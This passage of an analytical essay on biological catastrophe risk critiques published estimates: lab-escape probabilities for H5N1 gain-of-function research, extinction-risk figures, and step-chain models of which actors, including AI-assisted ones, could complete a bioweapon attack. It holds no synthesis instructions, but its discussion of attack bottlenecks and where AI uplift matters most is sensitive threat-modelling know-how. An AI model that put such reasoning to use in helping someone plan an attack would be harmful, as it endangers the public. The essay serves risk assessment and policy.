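The formula also holds E constant, which looks optimistic for a technology that is spreading. If E starts at 179,765 and grows by 3% a year while P stays fixed at one in a billion, the median survival time drops from 3,900 years to about 160. By then E would have reached about 20 million, which is still only 0.25% of the number of people alive today. With P at 1 in 10 million, the median falls less sharply, from 39 years to 26, because growth has less time to accumulate.

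Any reassurance drawn from a low P has a serious weakness, because a lifespan of thousands of years assumes that the number of capable actors stays constant for that long.

The model has no separate term for defence, so an analyst must represent vaccines, better surveillance or safer buildings through one of the existing parameters. A defence that makes a weapon incapable of ending civilisation by definition removes its owners from E. One that stops some attacks or prevents some accidents lowers P. But E and P then depend on what everyone else does, and counting trained people does not measure how well a society could protect itself against them.

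Steady progress in defence would change the long-run result. With a constant P above zero, however small, the probability of survival eventually approaches zero. But if E · P starts at 0.018 a year and falls by 2% every year, the expected number of catastrophes over all future time is about 0.9, and civilisation has a 41% chance of never suffering one. If P starts at one in a billion instead, the chance of lasting indefinitely is 99%. Ruin is certain in the two-parameter model because it assumes that the yearly risk never declines. Whether the risk will decline is an open question, and a 2% yearly fall would be hard for any policy to sustain for centuries.

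### The silent galaxy

The same assumption supports Sotos's answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy that seems to have had room and time for many. Because half the surviving civilisations are lost in each median lifetime, he calculates that only one in 10²⁴ remains after 80 median lifetimes. He suggests that such losses are compatible with Robin Hanson's "Great Filter", some obstacle that stops nearly all life from spreading visibly through space.

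Sotos specifies that the filter works only if civilisations develop advanced biotechnology before they settle widely among the stars. Its strength also depends on P. If settling other worlds takes a thousand years and E stays at 179,765, only one civilisation in 64 million survives long enough to do so when P is one in 10 million. When P is one in a billion, 84% do, so biotechnology filters out few of them.

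Cooper (2013) had proposed a similar explanation six years earlier in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*. He argues that every civilisation that learns to build rockets will almost immediately use the same computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. He also discusses how humanity might protect itself, mainly in the short term.

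According to Sotos, Cooper's model has about a thousand pathogen releases a year and gives a civilisation a lifespan of 8,000 years. These figures look incompatible. If each release were a separate chance to end civilisation, it would take eight million releases on average to do so, which seems too many when the pathogens are designed to kill everyone.

They could be compatible if the number of releases falls with the population. If ten billion people initially produce a thousand releases a year, and each release kills half of those still alive, only ten million people are left after about a year. Together they produce about one release a year, and the decline slows as their numbers shrink, taking some 8,400 years to reach about 1,200 people. If this guess is right, the 8,000 years measure how long a scattered remnant survives, and the civilisation that could build radio telescopes ended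 in the first year or so.

Cooper says "every community", and Sotos likewise assumes that the development is universal. Both arguments need it to be nearly universal, because a few exceptions would be enough to leave many very old civilisations, even if the average lifespan were low. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand has a yearly risk a thousand times lower than the others, perhaps because its biology is harder to attack. After 80 of the ordinary median lifetimes, about 95% of these lower-risk civilisations would still exist. The overall survival rate would then be close to one in a thousand, compared with one in 10²⁴ in the uniform model.

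Shared uncertainty also weakens the puzzle the models are supposed to solve. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on Drake's equation. Multiplying a single best estimate for each parameter gives a probability of less than one in 10³³ that humanity is alone in the galaxy. When Sandberg and his colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in each parameter, the probability rose to one in three. Slate Star Codex concedes that the individual values are open to dispute, but the objection to using single estimates does not depend on them.

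Relying on the average number of civilisations is the same mistake as using an average P. The chance that life begins on a suitable planet, for example, applies everywhere, so an error in it affects the estimate for the whole galaxy. The average number of civilisations can therefore be high even when there is a good chance that there are no others. If no others ever existed, we don't need a weapon to explain their absence. The silence is therefore weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves, and it helps little in choosing a value for P.

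## Counting laboratories that work with pandemic pathogens

Sotos could count scientists, but he had no data on how often any of them would cause a catastrophe. Researchers who study laboratory accidents have some relevant data. The actors are legitimate research groups, so most of the risk comes from mistakes, and some governments keep records of workers who occasionally catch the diseases they study. Dividing these infections by the number of laboratory-years gives a rate. Even so, two published estimates for the same kind of experiment differ by a factor of about 40 million.

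The experiments involved H5N1 bird flu, which has killed up to 60% of the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily among humans. In 2012, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka published work on altered strains that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. Supporters hoped the work would show which wild strains to watch, while critics feared that a lab worker would catch an altered virus and carry it home. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work while it assessed the risks.

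Analysts estimate the risk of a pandemic by multiplying the number of laboratories by the number of years, the infection rate per laboratory-year, and the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic. If the product exceeds a few per cent, they need the exact formula for aggregate risk, with laboratory-years in place of actors.

### From an infected worker to a pandemic

*The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) calculates its infection rate from a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). From 2004 to 2010, an average of 292 American laboratories had permission to handle the most tightly regulated pathogens, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years. In that time, four workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, caught infections that went undetected or unreported, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory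 per year. The true rate for level 3 must be higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, which the CDC did not list separately.

Klotz and Sylvester assumed that ten laboratories would do the research for ten years, which gives an 18% chance of at least one escape. An escape here means only that an infected worker leaves the building. They then used an earlier analysis by Klotz, which put the chance that such a worker starts a pandemic at 1% to 30%, depending on how contagious the virus is, how the worker commutes and whether infected acquaintances quarantine. Together, these figures imply a 0.2% to 5.8% chance of a pandemic over the decade.

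Klotz and Sylvester's headline figure is a worst-case 27% chance that an escape from one of ten laboratories starts a pandemic within a decade. They assume each laboratory has a 2.4% chance of an escape per year, which makes at least one escape in the decade 91% likely, and multiply the 91% by the 30% chance that an escape starts a pandemic. But at that rate the ten laboratories would have 2.4 escapes on average, and each escape could start a pandemic. Applying the 30% to every laboratory-year before combining them gives 51%, nearly twice their figure.

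The 2.4% is a poor fit for influenza, though. It comes from an official risk assessment for a planned laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance of an outbreak of foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease, at about 70% over 50 years. The Department of Homeland Security later lowered the 50-year estimate to 0.11%, which cut the yearly rate roughly a thousandfold. Reviewers from the National Research Council objected that the new figure relied on overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error.

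In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) started from a 0.2% chance per laboratory-year that a worker becomes infected. A simulation had estimated a 10% to 20% chance that the virus would then spread beyond control, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by the wider range gives a chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year of causing a pandemic.

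Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated the deaths. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of humanity, and they assumed that an altered strain might kill 1% to 60% of those infected. With a world population of seven billion, that makes 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. They give the range as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a mistake. They also give an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, whereas a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths gives an expected toll of only 200.

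A second set of records gives a much higher infection rate. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had three infections in 634,500 hours of work at biosafety level 3 between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have an infection about once a decade, some 50 times the rate estimated from the CDC data. The difference may be partly because the CDC counted everyone with permission to enter, however rarely they did so, and partly because some infections went unreported. Lipsitch and Inglesby give results for both sources, but later writers usually argue about the range from the CDC data.

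### How many laboratories do the work

At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 50 laboratories operating for ten years have a 5% to 39% chance of causing a pandemic. The table shows the same calculation for smaller numbers.

| Laboratories working for ten years | At 0.01% per laboratory-year | At 0.1% per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 14 | 1.4% | 13% |
| 35 | 3.4% | 30% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% |

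Probably fewer than fifty laboratories work with altered bird flu. Klotz (2016), in *A Role for the BWC in Oversight of Lab-created Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, suggested that perhaps more than 35 laboratories were creating or studying man-made pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Minimum Estimate of Number of Labs Influenza PPP Research Enterprise* (2019) covers only influenza. Its search of PubMed abstracts from 2012 to November 2018 found 17 relevant publications from 14 laboratories.

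The count of 14 is a minimum because it misses secret, commercial and unpublished work. But it also includes any group that published once in 2013 and then stopped, so fewer may have been active at any one time. The more recent *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* also uses 14 as the number for 2017. There seems to be no newer public count as of October 2026, and without one nobody can tell whether the number is rising.

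Far more laboratories could do such work than do it. Merler, Ajelli, Fumanelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, reported 38 laboratories worldwide at biosafety level 4, the highest, in 2010 and 2011. There was no official total for level 3, but they put the number at several thousand, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008. An accident with an altered virus can happen only in a laboratory that keeps one, so the accident risk depends on the 14 or 35 laboratories that do the research. The larger count matters for the risk of a deliberate attack, because an attacker might use a laboratory that has never worked on influenza.

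Counts of these laboratories range from 10 to 50, a fivefold difference that is small compared with the disagreement over how likely each laboratory is to cause a pandemic in a given year. Experience does little to settle that disagreement, because 14 laboratories working for seven years would have had a 91% chance of causing no pandemic even at a rate of 0.1% per laboratory-year.

### Once every 33 billion years

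Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that the historical rates ignored the precautions at his laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center. He recalculated the risk with those precautions included and concluded that a worker's infection would spread to others there less than once in 33 billion years.

He noted that none of the infections in the CDC data involved a virus, so he put the rate below one infection in 70,000 person-years, the total time worked by everyone with access. He then divided that rate by ten to account for sealed cabinets, training and a rule that staff handle animals in pairs. Allowing for vaccination (65% effective) and antiviral drugs after any exposure (80% effective) brought the estimate down to one infection in ten million person-years, or one in a million years for a laboratory with ten people.

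He started from Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of a 5% to 60% chance that an infection spreads. He divided this by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers should give off less virus, and by another 100 because quarantine would limit an exposed worker to at most one contact, a partner, instead of about 100 over five days. He then halved the result because the virus had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well in humans. This lowered the chance to between 2.5 and 30 in a million.

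The largest estimates on each side are 0.12% per laboratory-year and 3 in 100 billion. The table shows the parts of the difference between them, along with the answers in Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

| Reason for the lower estimate | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded infection with a virus | 4 | A record of zero is compatible with a much higher rate |
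| Ten people with access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Having access does not show how much time someone spends in the laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | For many pathogens the historical rate already includes it |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 | The same, and somebody must notice the exposure |
| Infected workers give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely, if everything works |
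| Quarantine | 100 | No data support it, and somebody must notice the infection |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | 2 | This contradicts the reason for using ferrets |

The first five steps make infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make onward spread 20,000 times less likely, which gives the factor of 40 million. Even without the two largest factors, which are 100 each, Fouchier's estimate would be about 4,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

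Lipsitch and Inglesby make a strong statistical objection to the first step. If the true rate of viral infections were 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.15%, there would still be a 5% chance of recording none. Zero recorded cases therefore can't rule out a rate almost as high as the original 0.2%. The evidence is even weaker because many of those laboratories presumably worked only on bacteria. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan have had accidental infections, and that such infections are generally under-reported.

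### Safeguards that fail together

Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, but Fouchier multiplies his factors as if each safeguard worked independently. Together the two are supposed to reduce the risk by a factor of 500. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, they reduce it by a factor of only about ten, because the people in the unnoticed tenth get neither, and better drugs would hardly help. Klotz and Sylvester cite a simulation by Merler and colleagues, of a population the size of the Netherlands, in which an escape had a 5% to 15% chance of going completely undetected.

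A single mistake can bypass nearly all the safeguards on the list. In three incidents at CDC laboratories, staff either sent dangerous material out of a secure facility believing it was harmless, or did not know that a sample contained a dangerous virus. The recipients had no reason to take special precautions, and the sending laboratory's sealed cabinets and staff vaccinations could not protect them.

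Some reduction for good practice is still reasonable, as Lipsitch and Inglesby agree. If we accept Fouchier's tenfold reduction for containment and the eightfold reduction in infectiousness that they consider possible, their range falls to between 1.25 and 15 in a million per laboratory-year. The top of that range is still half a million times Fouchier's rate. Fifty laboratories over ten years would then have a 0.06% to 0.7% chance of causing a pandemic, but only if all 50 take precautions like those in Rotterdam.

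Researchers justified the ferret experiments by saying that changes which help a virus spread among ferrets may also help it spread among humans. If ferrets are a poor guide to humans, an escaped virus is less dangerous, but the results are also less useful for spotting dangerous wild strains. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a case in which only a quarter of the altered strains would be dangerous to people. Their risk estimate would fall by a factor of four, a larger reduction than Fouchier's own adjustment, but health officials relying on the experiments would also pick the wrong strain three times out of four.

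Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, focuses on the infection rate. If 30 laboratories work for ten years, the chance of at least one escape is 45% at the CDC's rate and 0.03% at Fouchier's. Klotz argues that the potential death toll would be too high even if every laboratory were as safe as Fouchier says his is. This argument holds only if one accepts Fouchier's infection rate but rejects his figures for onward spread. At one infection per million laboratory-years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's most pessimistic assumptions about spread and deaths give about 960 expected deaths per laboratory-year. With Fouchier's figure for onward spread instead, even the largest death toll gives less than one expected death in 20 laboratory-years.

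In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier complained that Klotz had not explained how to adjust the rate for the safety measures. Klotz, in a comment published in the US National Institutes of Health's *Combined Public Comments* (2015), agreed that the probability of escape was the key challenge and repeated that Fouchier's value was probably much too low. Neither had a measurement of how much the safety measures reduce infections, and Fouchier had said that no exact numbers existed for the individual measures.

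Without such a measurement, Fouchier's tiny figure should have little influence on a decision. Suppose someone thinks Fouchier is 90% likely to be right and assigns the remaining 10% to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest rate. For 50 laboratories over ten years, the combined risk is 0.5%, and practically all of it comes from the possibility that Fouchier is wrong. Replacing his 33 billion years with 33 million would not visibly change the result.

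The low figure also matters for Fouchier's view that a natural influenza pandemic is orders of magnitude more likely than one from a laboratory. Over the last century, influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. At a rate of 0.1% per laboratory-year, 50 laboratories would cause a pandemic about every 20 years, more often than natural ones occur. With 14 laboratories and a rate of 0.01%, the interval would be about 700 years, and natural pandemics would be more common, as Fouchier argues, by a factor of more than 20.

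### From pandemics to extinction

Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, assessed the research for the US government in 2015. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite its report for a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this type of research in the United States causes a global pandemic. The upper figure, for the whole country, equals Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure for a single laboratory.

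The difference is larger when counting only altered bird flu that escapes through an infected worker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) uses mostly Gryphon's numbers and gives ten laboratories a 1.8 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic over ten years. That is more than 500 times lower per laboratory-year than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate and 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's highest.

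Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of human extinction, which Gryphon had not done. They doubled Gryphon's range because Gryphon had judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious as accidents. Then they multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States. This gives a yearly chance of a pandemic between 0.016% and 0.8%. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or an equally permanent disaster, which puts the yearly risk of that outcome between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million.

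Multiplying by four assumes that foreign laboratories are as safe as American ones, which Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted for countries with looser standards. This could make the estimate several times too low, but the last step, the 1 in 10,000 figure, matters far more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call that figure "somewhat arbitrary", though they consider it very conservative. No pandemic has come close to killing everyone, so the figure can't be calculated from past pandemics.

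Their policy conclusion depends on the assumption that one pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction. They estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems to reduce the risk of extinction would cost $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved, counting the lives of future generations. Preventing ordinary biological disasters would cost at least $250,000 per year of life saved. If only one pandemic in ten million led to extinction, the cost of reducing extinction risk would rise to between $31,000 and $1.6 million, and most of the advantage would disappear.

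A second method extrapolates from past attacks instead of counting laboratories. In records of biological and chemical terrorism, attacks become about three times rarer for every tenfold increase in deaths. Extending this pattern gives each attack a 14 in a million chance of killing more than five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war adds 0.5 in a million.

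The estimate extrapolates from terrorism records in which the deadliest biological attack killed five people to an attack that would kill a billion times as many. If attacks became four times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, instead of three, the estimate would drop about ninefold. The rate of one attack a year is also too high, because it includes hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody, while the formula is for attacks that kill at least one person. Counting only the fatal attacks in the records, two in about four decades, would lower the estimate roughly twentyfold.

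Other considerations could raise the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their models, which rest on historical data, leave out the danger they consider greatest, that new technology may let far more people make advanced biological weapons. Gryphon's accident rates, even multiplied by four, apply only to professional laboratories. If people could do the same work in a garage, nobody would know how many were doing it or have the infection records needed to calculate a rate.

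### Thorstad's criticism

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) doubts that these estimates support serious concern about extinction. He argues that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for their numbers, and that many of those numbers are orders of magnitude lower than the ones prominent effective altruists give. He also notes that Gryphon's report, which is about a thousand pages long, does not mention extinction, and that the largest death toll it modelled was 80 million.

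He argues mainly against Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. An existential catastrophe means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Adding Millett and Snyder-Beattie's higher laboratory estimate to both of their extrapolations gives 2.7 in a million a year, or about 1 in 4,600 over 80 years. Ord's figure is about 150 times higher. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's only number close to Ord's is the 2% median from an informal survey at a 2008 conference, which they consider subjective and unreliable.

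Thorstad accepts that pathogens escape from laboratories, but objects that Ord moves from these escapes to a much larger claim without an argument. The escapes may show that laboratories are not safe enough for viruses that could cause another pandemic like the 1918 influenza, which killed more than 50 million people, but nobody thinks a pandemic on that scale would have a 1 in 30 chance of ending civilisation for good. Similarly, he objects that Ord mentions the Soviet weapons programme's 9,000 scientists and its stockpiles, but leaves out an expert's judgement that it never produced a biological weapon able to change the outcome of a battle.

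These objections are strong against the step from pandemic to extinction, where no data support the figure of 1 in 10,000, but they do not affect the earlier steps. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero could still accept a 5% chance that laboratories will cause a pandemic within ten years, and tens of millions of deaths would be reason enough to restrict the research.

Thorstad wrote that nobody would expect 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 to include an existential catastrophe. A reader defending Ord commented that the repetitions should be of natural pandemics in general, some of which might kill a far larger share of the people they infect. The correction is fair, but natural diseases contribute little to Ord's total risk estimate.

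Thorstad also cites experts who find little evidence that do-it-yourself biology is dangerous. The reply was that it may be far more capable by 2085 than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have evidence about 2085 yet. This weakens Thorstad's appeal to current experts, but the lack of evidence also leaves Ord's 1 in 30 unsupported. Nearly all of that figure would have to come from wider access to the technology, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie left out of their calculation because they thought any estimate of it would be far more contentious than the rest.

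## Many weak actors against a few strong ones

Wider access to biotechnology mostly adds people with little money, equipment or experience, each much less likely to succeed than a government with a weapons programme. Sotos's model can't compare the two groups because it gives every actor the same yearly risk. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple model to make this comparison in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?*

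### A chain of steps

In the model, an actor must complete a chain of N steps to cause a biological event, and failure at any step ends the attempt. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) outlines the chain, largely in Sandberg and Nelson's own words. The chain starts with an "irresponsible, misguided, or malicious" intention, which leads to an idea, then to biological data, a living organism, tests and release. Because the intention can be irresponsible rather than malicious, the chain also covers some reckless projects that the malicious share, m, leaves out.

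Sandberg and Nelson assume that actors' power, which roughly means their resources, follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in power makes actors rarer by the same factor. If that factor were ten, then for every million actors with one unit of power there would be 100,000 with ten units and ten with 100,000 units. A bell curve would leave governments out of the model, because practically nobody would have a thousand times the average power.

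The chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Doubling a very weak actor's power barely raises the chance, but in the middle of the curve a little more power raises it a lot. The curve flattens at the top because the chance can't exceed 100%. If the steps are independent and equally hard, an actor with a chance q of completing each one has a chance q^N of completing all N. In the risk formula, q^N replaces the success probability s, which now differs from actor to actor.

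Extra power eventually stops adding danger, because the chance of success levels off while the number of actors that powerful keeps falling. A government that already completes nearly every step would gain little from a budget a hundred times larger, and few governments have a budget that large.

### A toy version

The toy version below uses invented numbers and replaces the smooth curves with three groups. A million weak actors complete each step 10% of the time, a thousand mid-level actors 50% of the time, and ten strong actors 90% of the time. All are equally willing to try. The table shows how many successes to expect if everyone tried once.

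| Steps | Million weak actors | Thousand middling actors | Ten strong actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 31 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | 7.3 |

The weak actors are the most likely source of an event when there are four or fewer steps, the middling actors when there are five to seven, and the strong actors when there are eight or more.

Sandberg and Nelson likewise report that if a biological event occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of required steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the more likely perpetrators.

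These findings concern who would be responsible for an event, but removing steps also makes an event more likely. In the toy version, if 1 in 1,000 actors in every group is malicious, the aggregate risk is 0.8% with eight steps and 68% with three. Almost all of the increase comes from the weak and middling groups, because the ten strong actors can have at most ten successes between them.

The number of weak actors matters much less than their chance of completing each step. If that chance is 10%, adding one step cancels out a tenfold increase in their number. Raising the chance to 20% on each of eight steps would give them 256 times as many successes. Misjudging the skill of the world's amateur biologists by a factor of two would therefore make a risk estimate badly wrong, even if the count of them were exact.

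Sandberg and Nelson conclude that the steps need to stay difficult and hard to bypass. In the toy version, adding one more step of the same kind cuts total successes by 85% for a chain of three steps, 53% for a chain of five, and 29% for a chain of eight. An extra step reduces successes most where weak actors are the main danger, because strong actors complete each step nine times out of ten.

### When one step is much harder than the rest

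In practice, steps are unlikely to be equally hard, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one is then the main limit on what actors can do. Suppose a million weak actors each have a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing a fifth. On average, 6.6 of them would complete all five. Making the four easy steps certain would raise this only to 10, because actors already complete them most of the time, while making success at the hard step ten times as likely would raise it to 66.

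Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that developing any new disease capable of causing a global catastrophe involves such a step. How far a disease spreads depends almost entirely on the surroundings it enters, so in his view nobody, not even a superintelligent AI, would have the data to predict the spread from the design alone. The developer would have to test version after version under realistic conditions, which Montague considers tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. Testing by release would be easier, but any effects the developer could easily observe would be just as visible to the authorities.

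Montague concludes that individuals and very small organisations could not afford the tests. States could, but they generally have easier ways to make war. He worries most about ideologically motivated groups that can pay for testing but are small enough to escape notice, such as Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshpuram commune in Oregon.

Montague presents this as a departure from Sandberg and Nelson, who by his account argued that weak actors as a class are "the bulk of the danger". The main result in their abstract is nearly the opposite, and his description fits only the short chains in which weak actors overtake powerful ones. This is odd, because he thanks both of them for criticising versions of his theory. If powerful actors are already the likelier perpetrators, a very hard step strengthens Sandberg and Nelson's result instead of overturning it.

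The case for worrying about middle-sized groups is less secure than the case for dismissing lone individuals. Suppose the toy version has four ordinary steps followed by the tests, and the ten strong actors complete the tests half the time. They would have 3.3 successes on average. To match them, the thousand middle-sized groups would each need a 1 in 19 chance of completing the tests, or 1 in 190 if states were ten times less willing to attack. Montague thinks the tests are prohibitive for anyone smaller, but he doesn't estimate how well middle-sized groups would do at them. He also has no measurements to support his figures for the tests' difficulty, and he offers the model because empirical data are lacking.

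His argument also applies only to new diseases. He accepts that nobody would need to test how a known disease spreads, but expects it to do less harm because doctors already understand it. A known disease could still do great harm. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) points out that even relatively mild pandemic viruses can kill more people than any nuclear device.

Montague goes further and rules out well-meaning scientists, whatever their resources, because nobody goes through many rounds of design and testing by accident. But scientists can have peaceful reasons for repeated tests, as in the bird flu experiments on ferrets, which were deliberate studies of how the virus spreads. Montague could reply that animal tests are poor predictors of how a disease will behave among people, but that would only make such an accident less likely.

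He would shift effort from controlling access to biological tools, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, to intelligence work, because large testing programmes leave traces. He argues that anyone who can afford the tests can get round the controls, and that the controls slow down researchers developing countermeasures. But if he is wrong about the hard step, dropping a control that stops nine out of ten weak actors would multiply their successes by ten. Even a modest chance that he is wrong is therefore reason to keep the controls, as long as they don't burden legitimate researchers much.

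### Skill that carries over

Skill, money and patience help with most of the steps, so someone who has completed four of them is probably more likely than others in the same group to complete the fifth. Multiplying the chances of the separate steps assumes there is no such difference.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 weak actors is as capable as a middling one. The group's average chance of success at each step rises only from 10% to 10.04%, but its expected number of successes over all eight steps rises from 0.01 to 3.9, as many as the entire middling group has. A few capable people can therefore account for nearly all the danger from a large group while barely changing its average.

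Disgruntled postdocs are similarly hard to classify as weak or strong, because they have modest salaries but work with expensive laboratory equipment and trained colleagues. Weak groups might also get help from strong ones. Montague remarks that a group releasing a new agent is only as capable as whoever developed it, which also means that a weak group could be as capable as a strong developer. If a government gave such a group a finished weapon, the group would only have to use it.

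Persistence also improves an actor's chances. Someone who gets two tries at each of eight steps, with a 10% chance of success per try, is about 170 times as likely to complete all eight as someone who gets one try at each. Repeated attempts cost money and give the police more chances to notice, so persistence helps most with projects that are cheap and easy to hide.

The number of steps depends partly on how an analyst divides up the task. If a step with a 10% chance of success is split into two equally difficult steps, each should be given a chance of about 32%. Leaving both at 10% would make success look ten times rarer, even though the task is the same. The barriers to biological attacks are also hard to identify, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes. The general finding that removing obstacles shifts the danger towards weaker actors still holds, but any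 claim that the shift happens at a particular number of steps is unreliable.

### Whether powerful actors would want to attack

The toy version assumes the same malicious share in every group, which is probably its least realistic assumption. States have territory and populations that an enemy can strike back at, and a contagious disease could return to the country that released it. GCSP argues that pandemic agents would be strategically useless to states, because they spread slowly and kill indiscriminately, but that terrorists might acquire and release them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) likewise considers large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, but it describes the record of attempts by terrorists and lone attackers as unnerving.

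How much this matters depends on the number of steps. In the eight-step chain, weak actors would have to be about 430 times as willing as strong ones to pose an equal danger. If states were a hundred times less willing than everyone else, the strong group's expected successes would fall from 4.3 to 0.04, still more than the weak group's 0.01. Nearly all the risk would then come from the middling groups, as Montague suspects. In the three-step chain, weak actors pose most of the risk anyway, so deterring states hardly changes the total.

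Willingness may also vary among individuals, and not necessarily in the same direction. By Righetti's rates, people with biology doctorates are 30 times as likely as the general public to try to make a virus. If this is right, the trained minority is both more capable and more willing, and the untrained majority adds even less to the risk than it would in a model that assumes everyone is equally willing.

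Deterrence has not always stopped states from using biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recount that Germany used them against animals in the First World War and that Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China in the Second. They know of no evidence that a state programme has tried to develop or deploy a weapon that could threaten humanity's existence. But they think mutual deterrence could give governments a reason to build one if politics became less stable or if the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, broke down.

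According to oliviahelens in *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, the US State Department's 2025 report affirmed that Russia and North Korea still maintain offensive programmes and raised concerns about whether Iran and China comply with the treaty.

The threat of retaliation can deter a government from ordering an attack, but it does little to prevent an accident in a weapons laboratory or theft by its staff. These may be the larger risks for a state with a weapons programme. The assumption that states act independently is also doubtful, since a war between great powers could make several of them more willing to attack at the same time.

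The comparison also depends on the size of the event. Sandberg and Nelson's model gives the likely perpetrator of an event, and a small attack presumably takes fewer or easier steps than a catastrophic one. Followers of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars with salmonella in 1984 without anything like a state's resources. Cases like this don't show that equally weak groups are the most likely source of a pandemic, because the chain of steps needed to cause one may be much harder to complete. The lack of pandemics started by states is not much evidence of safety either, because so few states have programmes to observe.

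### The same chain with AI

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) applies the chain to AI by comparing each imagined attack with and without AI's help. AI increases the risk if it raises the chance of success or the harm without lowering the other by more. The paper divides the chain into six steps and gives each a notional rating.

| Step | What happens | Chance of success |
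|---|---|---|
| Insight | Someone forms the intention to do harm | High |
| Idea | They choose a method and make a plan | High |
| Sequence | They obtain biological data | High |
| Biosystem | They create the physical pathogen | Low |
| Testing | They check whether it causes harm | Low |
| Dispersal | They release it | Medium |

On these ratings, AI matters most where it helps with the last three steps. If high, medium and low mean 90%, 50% and 10%, an actor has about a 1 in 270 chance of completing the chain. An AI model that made the first three steps certain would multiply that chance by only 1.37. A model that raised one of the two low ratings to medium would multiply it by five, and raising both would multiply it by 25. A test of whether a chatbot gives useful information may therefore be a poor measure of the overall risk if it covers only the steps that people could already complete.

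The percentages are invented. The paper gives none because the data do not exist, so it relies on expert judgement. It also warns that probability and harm are not independent. For instance, a more dangerous strain of salmonella would be harder to acquire, and severe or unusual illness would provoke a stronger response from health authorities. An attacker who aimed for greater harm would therefore be less likely to succeed and might not cause much more.

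The paper also assumes that AI tools cannot reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. The comparison depends heavily on this assumption, which was a judgement about the tools of 2024. If a tool replaces a step, the chain gets shorter, which shifts the danger towards weaker actors more than any other change does.

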